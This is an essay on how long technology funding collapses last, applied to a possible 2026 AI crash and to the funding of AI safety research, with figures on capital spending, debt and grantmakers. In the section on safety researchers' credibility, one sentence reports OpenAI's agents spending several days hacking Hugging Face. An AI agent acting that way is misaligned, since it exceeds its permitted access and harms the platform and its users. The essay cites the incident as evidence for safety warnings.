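Some skills that people learn in a boom aren't worth much later. In *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*, Hombert and Matray (2021) report that about a third of skilled people entering the French job market in the late 1990s went into information and communication technology. They used records that link workers to their employers to compare these people with similar workers who started in other industries.

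The technology workers started on wages about 5% higher than those of people who had avoided the boom, but fifteen years later they earned 6% less.

In *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation*, Hombert and Matray find that the gap was concentrated in scientific and technical jobs. They think it arose because technology was changing so quickly that new workers' skills soon went out of date. Job losses and weak demand for the industry's services after the crash didn't explain the gap, and the pattern of wages didn't fit the idea that the boom had attracted less able people. Easy money made the problem worse. Hombert and Matray report that more financing went to the firms whose workers' productivity would later decline most.

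This weakens the case for keeping a boom's workforce together regardless of expense. By the mid-1990s, someone who had spent five years mastering Lisp machines had little specialised knowledge that anyone could use. But the study covers one industry in one country, and wages are an imperfect measure of what knowledge is worth to a field. For example, few employers would have paid extra for neural network expertise in 1995, though companies were competing for it by 2015.

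### What funding cuts do to researchers

Better evidence on funding cuts comes from American universities. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) followed about 18,000 people who worked on research grants at 22 universities between 2001 and 2017. It compared people whose narrow field, such as cardiovascular disease research, had temporarily lost at least 40% of its federal funding with people whose field had never had such a cut.

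Researchers' results might get worse before a cut, and even help to cause it. Babina and colleagues therefore checked the years beforehand and found that the two groups had been following similar paths. After the cuts, the paths separated:

| Outcome for researchers in the affected fields | Change |
|---|---|
| Chance of founding a high-tech start-up | Fell by about 80% of the average chance |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled |
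| Publications | Fell about 15% |
| Total research funding | Fell 14% |
| Private research funding, in fields that receive any | Rose 29% |

Companies replaced some of the federal money, but researchers did different work with it. The publications that disappeared tended to be basic research in leading journals, while the extra patents tended to attract few citations. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish a result or start a company with it, whereas corporate contracts often give the sponsor broad rights to it. When a company ended up owning one of these patents, it was the company funding the research more than 40% of the time, compared with 1.6% under random matching.

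The affected researchers' own funding also stayed lower after federal funding for their field recovered. People who had recently won a grant could wait for the money to return, so the harm fell on those who hadn't. The drop in start-ups was largest among graduate students and recent PhDs.

Losing young founders could lengthen a collapse. In Goldfarb and colleagues' account of the dot-com crash, investors return when they see small companies succeed, and they will see fewer successes in a field whose students don't start companies. Babina and colleagues didn't test this, because they followed individual researchers rather than the recovery of whole fields. Their publication counts come from PubMed, a database of mostly medical research, so the 15% may not apply to engineering or computer science.

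### When scattering helps

People who leave a field can also take its ideas to someone who will pay for them. According to the National Research Council, the early computer industry hired people trained at America's nuclear weapons laboratories. Cuthbert Hurd moved from the Oak Ridge laboratory to IBM in 1949 and ran IBM's applied science department. RAND, a think tank that worked for the air force, trained hundreds of programmers for an air-defence system. Researchers at Berkeley gave away the code for Ingres, an early relational database, and several then started companies or took the technology back to existing firms.

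The US Navy didn't want to lose its wartime codebreakers' skills when it shrank after the Second World War, so it supported a private company, Engineering Research Associates, founded in January 1946. The company later built computers, and Remington Rand, one of the first commercial computer makers, bought it in 1952.

Scattering a field's researchers is more likely to shorten a collapse when a few people can preserve the knowledge and other employers have a use for it. Neural networks met both conditions. A researcher needed only a computer and some data, so Hinton could continue in Toronto while others at Bell Labs built networks that read cheques. A fusion team would find it much harder to continue its work after scattering, because its physicists and magnet engineers need to work together and need a very expensive machine.

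Even for neural networks, scattering plainly didn't produce a fast recovery, though without it the wait might have been longer still.

The loss of workers probably lengthens a funding collapse when their new jobs are too good to leave. Crypto may have this problem now. A programmer who leaves for an AI company keeps most of the skills a crypto project needs, but the project would have to outbid the AI company to rehire them.

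### Whether defence money attracts private money

A defence agency can pay for research with no prospect of profit if the armed forces might use it. It can also buy the first products, when they are too expensive or unreliable for anyone else. Janeway thinks such purchases were essential to the success of digital technology. Early orders from the US Defense Department let chipmakers practise until they could make reliable chips cheaply. By 1980, private investors could finance companies that sold computers to ordinary businesses.

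Government funding accounted for about three quarters of the American computer field in the 1950s. IBM built its 701 computer partly because it expected two nuclear weapons laboratories to buy at least one each. As late as 1963, federal contracts paid for about 35% of IBM's research and development.

Public funding also continued when companies cut back. IBM and AT&T started small AI programmes in the 1950s but reduced them when marketable results looked more than a decade away, according to the National Research Council. General Electric and a few other companies had a similar experience with early virtual reality. DARPA and other federal agencies kept funding university research in both areas until companies could make products from it.

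The National Research Council mostly studied technologies that succeeded, so these histories can't show how often military support fails to produce a successful technology, or whether companies would have paid for the same research themselves. Economists call it "crowding out" when public money replaces private money, and "crowding in" when it attracts more of it.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested which of the two happens, using data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on firms in France. They used changes in defence research spending because governments may give more money to industries that are already growing, which would make a simple comparison of industries misleading. A war or a change of government can raise a country's defence research budget for reasons unrelated to an industry's commercial prospects,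 and some industries, such as aerospace, reliably receive more of the increase than others. By predicting how much each industry would receive, they could estimate how the extra money affected private research.

A 10% increase in government-funded research led to 5% to 6% more private research in the same industry or firm, which is clear evidence of crowding in. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries, and the additional research made companies more productive. ITIF (2019), a US think tank's summary of an early version of the study, gives a smaller effect of 4.3% for defence research.

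The size of that effect in dollars depends on how much companies already spend. Suppose the government puts $100 million a year into an industry's research and companies put in $300 million. An extra $10 million of public money would bring in $15 million to $18 million of private money. But if a collapse had cut private research to $20 million, the same percentages would bring in only about $1 million.

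Military money may therefore do more to sustain a healthy field than to revive one that investors have already left. This is an extrapolation, because the study measured ordinary changes in funding rather than collapses.

Babina and colleagues found that private funding rose when federal funding fell. This and the results of Moretti and colleagues can both be true, because the two studies measured different kinds of private spending. Moretti and colleagues measured research that companies carry out themselves, which may benefit from public research nearby. Babina and colleagues measured what companies pay university researchers, who have good reason to look for corporate sponsors when their federal grants run out. After a federal cut, companies might give more to university researchers while doing less research of their own.

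The armed forces also have to want something close to what civilian customers want. A chip that works in a missile can work in an office computer, with some changes. Airlines got much less from supersonic fighters, because the fighters' engines didn't suit passenger flights.

### When the military funder leaves

A field that depends on one military agency can collapse when that agency withdraws its support. Whirlwind, a computer project at MIT, nearly collapsed this way. The navy originally wanted it for a flight simulator, and the project's leader, Jay Forrester, planned to spend $875,000 over two years. By 1947 he expected the computer alone to cost almost $3 million. In 1949 Whirlwind was taking nearly 65% of the mathematics budget at the Office of Naval Research. In 1951 the office planned to cut the project's yearly funding by 78%, from $1.15 million to $250,000.

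The air force saved Whirlwind because it needed a fast computer to track incoming bombers. The project led to SAGE, the American air-defence system, and Whirlwind's magnetic memory spread through the computer industry. A field is safer with two possible military customers than with one, even if both belong to the same government. When DARPA reduced its AI funding after 1987, civilian agencies offset at least the first cuts, but they couldn't replace the private customers who were also leaving.

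A government funder can also withdraw from a field for reasons unrelated to the research. The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, built the country's first working stored-program computer in 1950 and hoped to become the government's centre of computing expertise. It then became caught up in a political controversy over battery additives. Its research budget shrank drastically, and its leading role in computing ended by the mid-1950s.

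Defence agencies can cut their funding for a field because companies are funding it. In 2004, DARPA's budget for computer science research at universities fell 43%, from $214 million to $123 million. Babina and colleagues report that one of the government's reasons was that companies were giving universities more money. Military funding is therefore a less reliable backup than it seems. If defence agencies withdraw while companies are spending freely, a field may have lost its public funding by the time the companies stop.

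## How long an AI funding collapse might last now

AI funding had not collapsed by early December 2026. Companies were still spending heavily on AI, but investors increasingly doubted that they would get their money back. Shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). The Nasdaq Composite fell 17.9% over the same weeks, though neither figure measures funding.

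### Share prices and spending

Some of Nvidia's fall had little to do with demand for AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after a scandal, and US regulators are reportedly looking into the company's accounting. But credit was also tightening, US voters had just backed moratoriums on new data centres, and investors feared that AI spending couldn't continue. Technology shares rallied on 23 November and fell again the next day, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026).

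In the middle of this, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering ever. Its shares sold for $83 on 19 November, briefly reached $115.10 and closed the next day at $88.91.

Spending plans barely changed. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion, but only because suppliers were late. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

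That capital spending would be nearly three times what private investors worldwide put into AI companies in 2025, so it is the best main measure of a new collapse, even though some of it pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. If it peaked at $1 trillion in 2027, a fall of a third would take it to about $670 billion. It was about $250 billion in 2024, so even after a collapse, AI could have far more money than it had three years before the peak.

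The clearest weakness is at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue (a yearly figure projected from recent sales) was $50 billion at the end of November, and that the company had expected nearly 20% more. OpenAI also cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. A source told CNBC that OpenAI still considers the broader trend strong.

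### The AI collapse of 2021 to 2023

AI funding has already slumped once this decade. Beating, a Chinese outlet, studied how AI booms end using a database it built of 914 AI companies and 1,742 funding rounds and valuations. Huxiu published the findings in *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026).

Beating took its yearly totals from Stanford University's AI Index, which show private AI investment worldwide falling 28%, from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023. Investment has not halved in any year since 2013, and its largest one-year fall was 22%, in 2022. Senator cites more than $252 billion for 2024 from the same index, but that figure is for corporate investment, which also includes acquisitions.

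The 28% fall is in current dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 12% over those two years, so in constant dollars investment fell by about 36%, just enough to count as a funding collapse. The collapse had ended by 2025, when investment reached $344.7 billion, about twice the 2021 peak after adjusting for inflation. It therefore lasted four years at most. Adding it to the 14 earlier collapses does not change the estimated median length of 21 years.

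Individual branches of AI were much less stable. Beating compared each branch's inflation-adjusted funding with the previous year's and found that it fell by more than half in 14 of 84 cases. Funding for business AI and office automation peaked in 2021 and averaged 86% below that peak over the next two years. The equivalent falls were 75% for AI in health care and 67% for computer vision.

Funding recovered in some branches of AI. Self-driving companies raised $11.1 billion in 2021, $1.7 billion in 2023 and $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Most of these companies gained little from the recovery, because Waymo alone received 68% of the money raised between 2024 and 2026. In the earlier boom, the best-funded company, Cruise, received 23%.

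Beating concludes that money moves between branches of AI and rarely leaves the field. It identifies only one real winter, in the late 1980s, and illustrates its depth with attendance at the AAAI conference, which fell 74%, from 5,334 people in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993.

After the next collapse, investors may find it harder to move their money to other branches of AI. AI received 35% of US venture capital in 2021, spread over several branches. In 2026 it received 83%. In Beating's database, the developers of the most advanced models raised $294.2 billion in eleven months, compared with $1.1 billion in all of 2022. The other branches are far too small to absorb that much, and many of their products run on those developers' models.

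### How long the equipment will be useful

Fitzgerald reports that about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which Google expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, which it expects to use for between seven and 40 years. These lifespans are accounting estimates, and a chip can lose most of its resale value long before its owner stops using it.

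Whether the spending pays off depends heavily on which estimate is right. Suppose the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026, all of them divide it as Google does, and their data centres last 20 years on average. That year's purchases would cost about $92 billion for each year of use. If the servers and networking equipment lasted only four years, as O'Shei estimates for AI chips, the cost would be about $131 billion a year. Neither figure includes electricity, staff or interest.

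The short working life of AI chips could make a collapse shorter as well as deeper. A surplus of chips would shrink by itself, unlike a surplus of fibre. If people kept using AI, owners would have to start buying chips again within about six years.

But they might not need to spend as much. If new chips do the same work for a fraction of the price, spending could stay below its peak for many years even as AI use grows, as happened with telecom equipment after 2000.

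Buildings and grid connections should keep their value better than chips, because they can serve several generations of them. If more places restrict new data centres, sites that already have power will also become harder to replace. This would help whoever owns the sites after a crash, but the dot-com history gives little reason to think it would bring investors back sooner.

### Where the researchers are

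AI researchers are much more evenly divided between countries than AI investment is. The Carnegie Endowment studied people who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and estimated that 41% of top researchers worked in China in 2025 and 34% in the United States. Yet in the AI Index, the United States has 83% of private AI investment and China has 3.6%. The index understates China's share because it misses most money from state and local government funds, as Huxiu explains.

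A collapse centred on American companies might leave a large part of the world's AI research running. Worldwide funding would still collapse, because so much of the money is American.

Researchers in the United States depend heavily on a few employers. In Beating's data, 38% of the founders of leading American model developers came from other such developers, and 27% came from large technology companies. Large companies also take in staff from failed start-ups. Of 21 generative AI application companies that had closed or sold themselves, 19 were either acquired or made a deal in which the buyer licensed their technology and hired their staff.

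Larger companies have so far kept skilled people in the field by hiring them from struggling startups. In 2024, for example, Google paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founder Noam Shazeer, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy two years later. But if capital spending collapsed, the companies that usually hire these researchers would be cutting back.

### Military and civilian customers

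Military demand is too small to replace what private companies spend. The US Defense Department asked Congress for about $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, less than 2% of the four companies' planned capital spending that year. If the companies cut their spending by a third, the shortfall would be around $240 billion. Defence agencies could keep particular laboratories and suppliers going, as they did for early computing, but they couldn't end the collapse.

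Civilian customers matter far more. OpenAI has sales of $50 billion a year, whereas fusion and supersonic airliners had no product to sell in the 1970s. Senator cites an AI Index finding that 78% of organisations used AI for at least one function, and one from an MIT project that 95% of companies' generative AI trials were failing. Both findings are based on earlier, weaker models. They are compatible, because a company can use a chatbot every day and still fail to build something profitable with it.

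Having customers would probably do more to keep AI companies' work going than to keep investors funding it, as was the case for the dot-coms. An AI company with $50 billion in sales can continue without new investors only if it can operate on that income, which may mean training smaller models or charging more.

### How much depends on debt

Until 2026 the largest technology companies could pay for most of their data centres out of profits. Their free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion over the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

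Borrowing has made up the difference. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Federal Reserve figures in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Another market estimate, $599 billion, covers a different set of deals, and the Fed's total excludes some private placements (*AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026*, EconoTimes, 2026).

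Much of the risk doesn't appear as debt at all. The Fed counted more than $3 trillion in other commitments at Nvidia, the four big spenders, Broadcom and Oracle:

- **Leases that haven't started**, worth more than $1 trillion. Developers use these to borrow money for construction.
- **Take-or-pay contracts and guarantees**, worth more than $2 trillion together. Under a take-or-pay contract, a company pays for computing capacity whether or not it uses it.

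Chip designers often guarantee lenders a minimum resale value for the chips that smaller companies put up as collateral (樊, 2026, *美联储重磅报告*). If Nvidia guarantees that a $30,000 chip will be worth $12,000 in four years, and the chip then sells for $4,000, Nvidia owes $8,000. These guarantees could cause particular trouble in a crash, because the prices of all used chips would fall at once and Nvidia would owe many of these payments just as its own sales were falling.

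The $3 trillion is a maximum, spread over many years, so it can't simply be added to the debt. The contracts could slow a collapse at first, because companies would have to keep paying for capacity they ordered in the boom. Those payments would leave them less to spend on anything new, which could delay the recovery.

Credit investors already expect some companies to fail. The yield on a five-year bond from CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing capacity, rose from 10% in July to 15% in October, according to The Economist, quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied a more than 60% chance of default within five years.

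If lenders expect to recover 40% of their money after a default, they expect to lose 60%. A 60% chance of default over five years is roughly 18% a year, so insuring the debt should cost about 0.18 × 0.6, or 11% of the debt each year. Sellers of this insurance also charge extra for taking the risk, so the true chance of default is probably lower than the one calculated from the price.

The economist Brad DeLong expects an AI crash to resemble the one in 2000, leaving cheap and useful technology behind, as long as companies fund most of the construction with shares and venture capital. That seems less true now. Losses would fall partly on life insurers, bond funds and private lenders, and the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies and others involved in the boom, including electricity companies. Such losses would do more damage to the wider economy but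 wouldn't necessarily prolong the funding collapse.

### Three ways for the boom to end

Senator, whose comparison with the expert systems of the 1980s appeared in 2026, describes three ways a boom can end:

- **Disillusionment:** The technology fails to meet inflated expectations. Companies stop trials, research money dries up, and people avoid the term "AI". This is what happened to expert systems.
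- **Realism:** The boom deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can and can't do, and it becomes one component of larger systems.
- **Explosion:** The technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. Senator gives the internet as an example, despite its "growing pains".

Both booms needed special hardware. Small companies made Lisp machines, mostly for research laboratories, whereas some of the world's richest companies make and buy today's AI chips. Those companies can survive a few bad years, which a start-up selling Lisp machines usually couldn't.

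Senator's endings describe what happens to the technology, but funding can follow a different course. The internet transformed the world and its investors still waited 21 years, so a successful technology doesn't guarantee a short collapse.

Senator also warns that competition could lead companies to release AI without understanding its risks. A disaster that killed many people or caused large financial losses could then lead to heavy regulation and cut off funding for research as well as products. Gene therapy's first collapse also began with accidents.

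Most published forecasts are about whether the boom will end, and few cover how long a slump would last. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (Storm, 2025) predicts that the industry's strategy of using ever more data, chips and money must fail and that the data-centre bubble will pop. Models have improved a lot in the year since, which counts against the prediction that the strategy must fail. The bubble could still pop, because a technology can work well and still earn too little to repay its builders.

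Krugman's *After the Bubble Bursts* (2026) comes closest to forecasting how long an AI funding collapse would last. Krugman concludes that if AI is a bubble, which he doesn't claim is definite, its collapse would almost surely cause a recession, probably worse than the one after the dot-com boom. Even after a short recession, he expects a "painfully slow" recovery, with unemployment high for several years.

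That is a forecast for the whole economy, and AI funding could recover before or after employment does. A recession would probably lengthen a funding collapse, though, since customers would have less to spend. Lower interest rates might not help much at first. Krugman points out in *Warning* that the Federal Reserve's cuts after 2000 set off brief rallies in technology shares but didn't stop their fall.

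### Ranges for the length

The length of a collapse depends on how far funding falls and how fast it grows afterwards. If growth after the trough is steady, the time from trough to full recovery is:

years = ln(peak ÷ trough) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth)

If funding halves and then grows by 10% a year, the formula gives a recovery time of ln(2) ÷ ln(1.1), or 7.3 years, so funding first regains its peak in the eighth year. The table adds two years for the fall. Growth rates are adjusted for inflation.

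| Fall from the peak | Length with 10% growth | Length with 25% growth |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 7 years | 4 years |
| Half | 10 years | 6 years |
| 84%, as for the dot-coms | 22 years | 11 years |

The case for a short collapse is that funding wouldn't fall far and would then grow quickly. AI already has paying customers, its largest backers are rich, its surplus chips would wear out, and private investment recovered from the last slump within four years. Unlike gene therapy in 1999, AI doesn't obviously need a new technique before anyone can sell it.

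An AI funding collapse now could last a long time, partly because the boom has been so steep. Capital spending at the four companies has almost tripled since 2024, and venture capital took far longer to recover from the steep boom of the late 1990s than from the gentler one before 1989. The present boom also depends on one kind of technology and, increasingly, on borrowed money. If several companies sell similar models, competition could hold prices down even while demand grows, as it did for electricity and bandwidth.

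These arguments lead to different ranges for how long a collapse might last, depending on what goes wrong. The ranges are judgements based on a handful of past cases, and they cover the time from peak funding to full recovery in constant dollars.

| What happens | Closest past cases | Likely length |
|---|---|---|
| Spending levels off or falls by less than a third | US nanotechnology budget | No collapse, but perhaps many years below the peak |
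| Credit tightens while customers keep buying | AI after 2021, private fusion after 2022 | 3 to 6 years |
| People use AI widely but it earns too little | Dot-coms, telecom networks | 10 to more than 20 years |
| Models stop improving before they earn enough | Gene therapy after 1999, expert systems | 12 to more than 25 years |

Low earnings best fit the warning signs of autumn 2026, because OpenAI missed its sales target while the big spenders' cash was running down. But one missed target is weak evidence, and OpenAI's rivals may be winning the customers it expected.

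A technical failure would be the hardest to recognise early, because researchers could keep promising that the solution was close. Beating collected 239 dated public predictions about AI made since 1958, and gives outcomes for 124 of them. Only 13 came true on time. Another 89 haven't come true, and half of those 89 have already taken at least 3.7 times as long as promised. The sample leans heavily towards self-driving cars and Elon Musk, who made 78 of the predictions.

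Several signs would help to tell the cases apart:

- **Sales compared with use.** If both keep growing after investors pull back, the problem is probably credit. If use grows while sales stall, prices are falling too fast for companies to recover their costs.
- **Spending plans for 2027.** The four companies should give firmer figures with their results early in the year. Cuts by all four would matter much more than a delay at one.
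- **Prices of used chips.** If three-year-old chips still rent for enough to cover their costs, the surplus is small. Falling rents would soon lead to claims on the guarantees.
- **Who can still borrow.** A default at CoreWeave alone would suggest a shake-out among weaker companies. Trouble for Amazon or Google in selling bonds would point to a much longer collapse.
- **What better models earn.** If customers stop paying more for each improvement, companies will have little reason to finance the next one, even if the models are still getting better.

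## Planning AI safety research through a downturn

AI safety research aims to make AI systems reliable and controllable. Outside the AI companies, it depends mostly on donors, many of whom made their money from technology shares. A crash in those shares could therefore cut its funding even if the research were going well.

For now, the field has more money than ever. Thirteen grantmakers expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, up from about $570 million in 2025, based on our sum of the figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Both totals are rough because some grants pass through two funders and several amounts are estimates.

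### Who pays in 2026

| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Link to AI share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Main donors made their fortune at Facebook and invested early in Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Depends on the donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | Invested early in Anthropic |
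| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | Takes no money from major AI companies or their employees |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Both donors invested early in Anthropic |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | Shares those two donors, among others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million | Depends on its various donors |
| Five smaller funders | $53 million | Varies |

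Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provides more than half of the total. Its commitments to technical safety research, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also directed more than $200 million from other donors across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

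The funders are less independent of each other than they look. Anthropic's 2021 announcement of its first funding round listed Moskovitz, the programmer Jaan Tallinn, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Macroscopic (under an earlier name) among the investors. The grantmakers these investors run or finance, together with the OpenAI Foundation, account for about three quarters of the money expected in 2026.

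An organisation can have several funders and still face a single risk if the people financing those funders invested in the same company. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research laboratory, secured over $30 million of commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and early investors in Anthropic finance all three.

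AI companies employ many safety researchers but rarely publish what those teams cost. Their support for outside researchers is easier to see. Nvidia has promised UK researchers computing worth $250 million over five years, and Mercor, which sells AI training data, has promised $5 million in grants. A fund that the leading AI companies set up in 2023 with more than $10 million now seems to be winding down.

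Government grants are small by comparison. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has a little over £27 million, some of it from companies and foundations. AI Forge, a US programme run by DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers university teams about $1.5 million each for one year. These budgets don't depend directly on share prices, but a recession could shrink them.

Anthropic and its staff could soon become much larger donors than any of these. The company has put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund, employees have pledged some of theirs, and the company matches those pledges. Together these were worth about $156 billion in the first hours of trading and $144 billion two trading days later (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). That $12 billion drop is more than six times what the thirteen grantmakers expect to give in all of 2026. Nobody knows how much of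 this money will go to safety research.

Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged 80% of their own shares. The pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private price in October (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*), and $112 billion at the November offering price. But it isn't legally binding, and the founders may have to wait until late 2027 to sell most of their shares, while many employees must wait until spring.

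Even a severe crash would leave a lot of money. If Anthropic's shares fell by 84%, as venture investment did after 2000, the $144 billion would shrink to $23 billion, enough to fund safety grants at this year's level for twelve years. The greater danger is that donors would delay their gifts, change their minds or choose other causes.

### What happened when FTX failed

The founders of the crypto exchange FTX launched a charitable fund, the Future Fund, in February 2022. They planned to give at least $100 million that year, and perhaps $1 billion, to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other long-term causes. By September the fund had committed about $160 million. Its staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

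Some grantees lost money they had planned to spend. Others had received their grants but had to worry that FTX's creditors would demand the money back. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several other organisations, agreed to repay $26.8 million. The Alignment Research Center, a safety research nonprofit, said it would return $1.25 million. FTX's new managers went to court for information about $6.5 million that the exchange had paid to the Center for AI Safety.

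Within weeks, Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost their funding to apply for emergency grants, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered fast grants. But Open Philanthropy also paused most of its new grants for long-term causes and raised its standards for funding. It had less money too, because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, fell 64% in 2022.

Normal funding took longer to recover. In 2024 Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to AI safety, about as much as the Future Fund had committed to all its causes in 2022. That suggests the gap the Future Fund left closed within about two years. We can't tell whether funding for the whole field collapsed, because there are no reliable totals for 2022 and 2023.

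Open Philanthropy's rescue after the crypto crash may be hard to repeat. Meta's shares nearly tripled in 2023, which restored much of the fortune behind Open Philanthropy while crypto was still in trouble. In an AI crash, the donors who might step in could lose money too, because they own shares in the same industry as the donors who have to stop giving.

Gifts of Anthropic shares should be safer from creditors than FTX's grants were, because FTX's founder had stolen customers' money. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, says people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good, have learned not to depend too heavily on one funder (Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Coefficient Giving's share of the thirteen grantmakers' total is expected to fall from about 72% in 2025 to 54% in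 2026, but losing it would still remove more than half of the total.

A small grant can have a large effect when funding is scarce. In August 2023, four donors gave $143,000 through Manifund to start a research group called Timaeus, according to *Regranting in 2026*. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new organisation that has received Coefficient Giving's largest safety grant, $160 million. Manifund chose this example to raise money, so the result is much better than usual.

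### Would a crash hurt or help?

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in 2024 that an AI crash would hurt safety research in two ways. Donors would have less to give, probably just as their other investments were falling. People who had warned about powerful AI would look like alarmists who had believed in a bubble, which would make new laws harder to pass for some years. Each problem could make the other worse, because cancelled projects and hostile press coverage damage morale. Todd thought the loss of funding would probably be smaller than the loss after FTX collapsed.

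Remmelt Ellen's *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025) argues that a crash would be the best chance to restrict AI companies, because they would be short of money and distracted, journalists would turn on them, and the public would be angry about the waste. Ellen agrees with Todd that people would ridicule talk of powerful AI, and therefore recommends that campaigners work with people who already have complaints, such as artists, privacy advocates and families targeted by deepfakes, and be ready to use civil disobedience.

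Readers objected that a crash might not weaken AI companies much, because the companies can quickly cut their spending on training and research, and a surplus of computing would lower their other costs. They also argued that larger companies would buy those that failed, and that people would keep using their products. Ellen accepted that a crash would not stop the companies without an organised movement.

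Crashes can produce binding laws quickly. President Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002, nine days after WorldCom filed for bankruptcy. But it tightened the rules on company accounts because accounting fraud had made people angry. Stricter supervision of gene therapy trials followed a patient's death rather than investors' losses.

An AI crash would therefore be more likely to lead to rules on debt, accounting or data centres than to rules on testing dangerous models. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a set of proposals for the US Congress, mostly fits this pattern. It calls for prosecuting fraud, protecting workers and passing a version of the Glass–Steagall Act, the 1933 law that separated ordinary banks from investment banks. It also proposes a new regulator, which could take on safety testing if campaigners had a workable plan ready.

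How much credibility safety researchers lost would depend on why the boom ended. If AI models stopped improving, many warnings would look wrong. If the models worked well but earned too little to repay investors, critics would find the warnings harder to dismiss. In 2026 OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that incident would still support the warnings after a fall in share prices. Todd's concern about looking alarmist was more justified in 2024, when researchers had fewer incidents to point to.

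### Does slower progress make up for lost money?

A crash might slow AI progress, giving safety researchers more time before AI becomes dangerous. Suppose that is five years away and a crash delays it by two. Researchers would have seven years instead of five, so they could do the same total amount of work with 5/7 of the yearly funding. The delay would make up for a cut of up to 29%. More generally:

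largest cut the delay makes up for = delay ÷ (time left + delay)

| Time left before the crash | Two-year delay | Five-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 40% | 63% |
| 5 years | 29% | 50% |
| 15 years | 12% | 25% |

Todd thought a halving of AI share prices might add a couple of years to his forecast. On these figures, a two-year delay would not make up for losing half the field's funding, even if the original forecast had left only three years.

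The formula may undervalue time. Funders usually pay for the best projects first, so a 29% cut in funding should remove less than 29% of the useful work. Some research also takes years regardless of funding. On the other hand, a team that breaks up may not get back together, and extra time is of little use once researchers have left the field.

A crash might also barely slow AI. If credit tightened but customers kept buying, companies could keep improving their models even as donors' shares fell. Ellen worries that cheap leftover chips and less pressure to release products would let researchers try new designs, some of which could be much more efficient. Safety organisations would then have less money and little or no extra time, so they shouldn't plan on a delay.

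### Selling AI shares or holding them

Donors can protect their future grants by selling AI shares before a crash. The argument for holding them, a strategy known as mission hedging, is that they should rise most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety research is most urgent. The main objection is that other donors with AI shares would be richer then too, so the best projects would already have funding.

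Suppose a donor has $100 million in AI shares, with an equal chance that they rise to $180 million or fall to $20 million. The average is $100 million, so holding has no financial advantage over selling. Let *b* be how much good a dollar does after a boom, compared with a dollar after a crash. The expected good from each choice is:

holding = (180 × b + 20) ÷ 2

selling = (100 × b + 100) ÷ 2

If a dollar does twice as much good after a boom as during it, holding AI shares scores 190 and selling them scores 150. If it does half as much, holding scores 55 and selling scores 75. The scores are equal when a dollar does the same good in both periods (*b* = 1), so the decision in this example depends only on whether money helps safety research more in a boom or in a crash. A donor who expects AI shares to beat the market has another reason to hold them.

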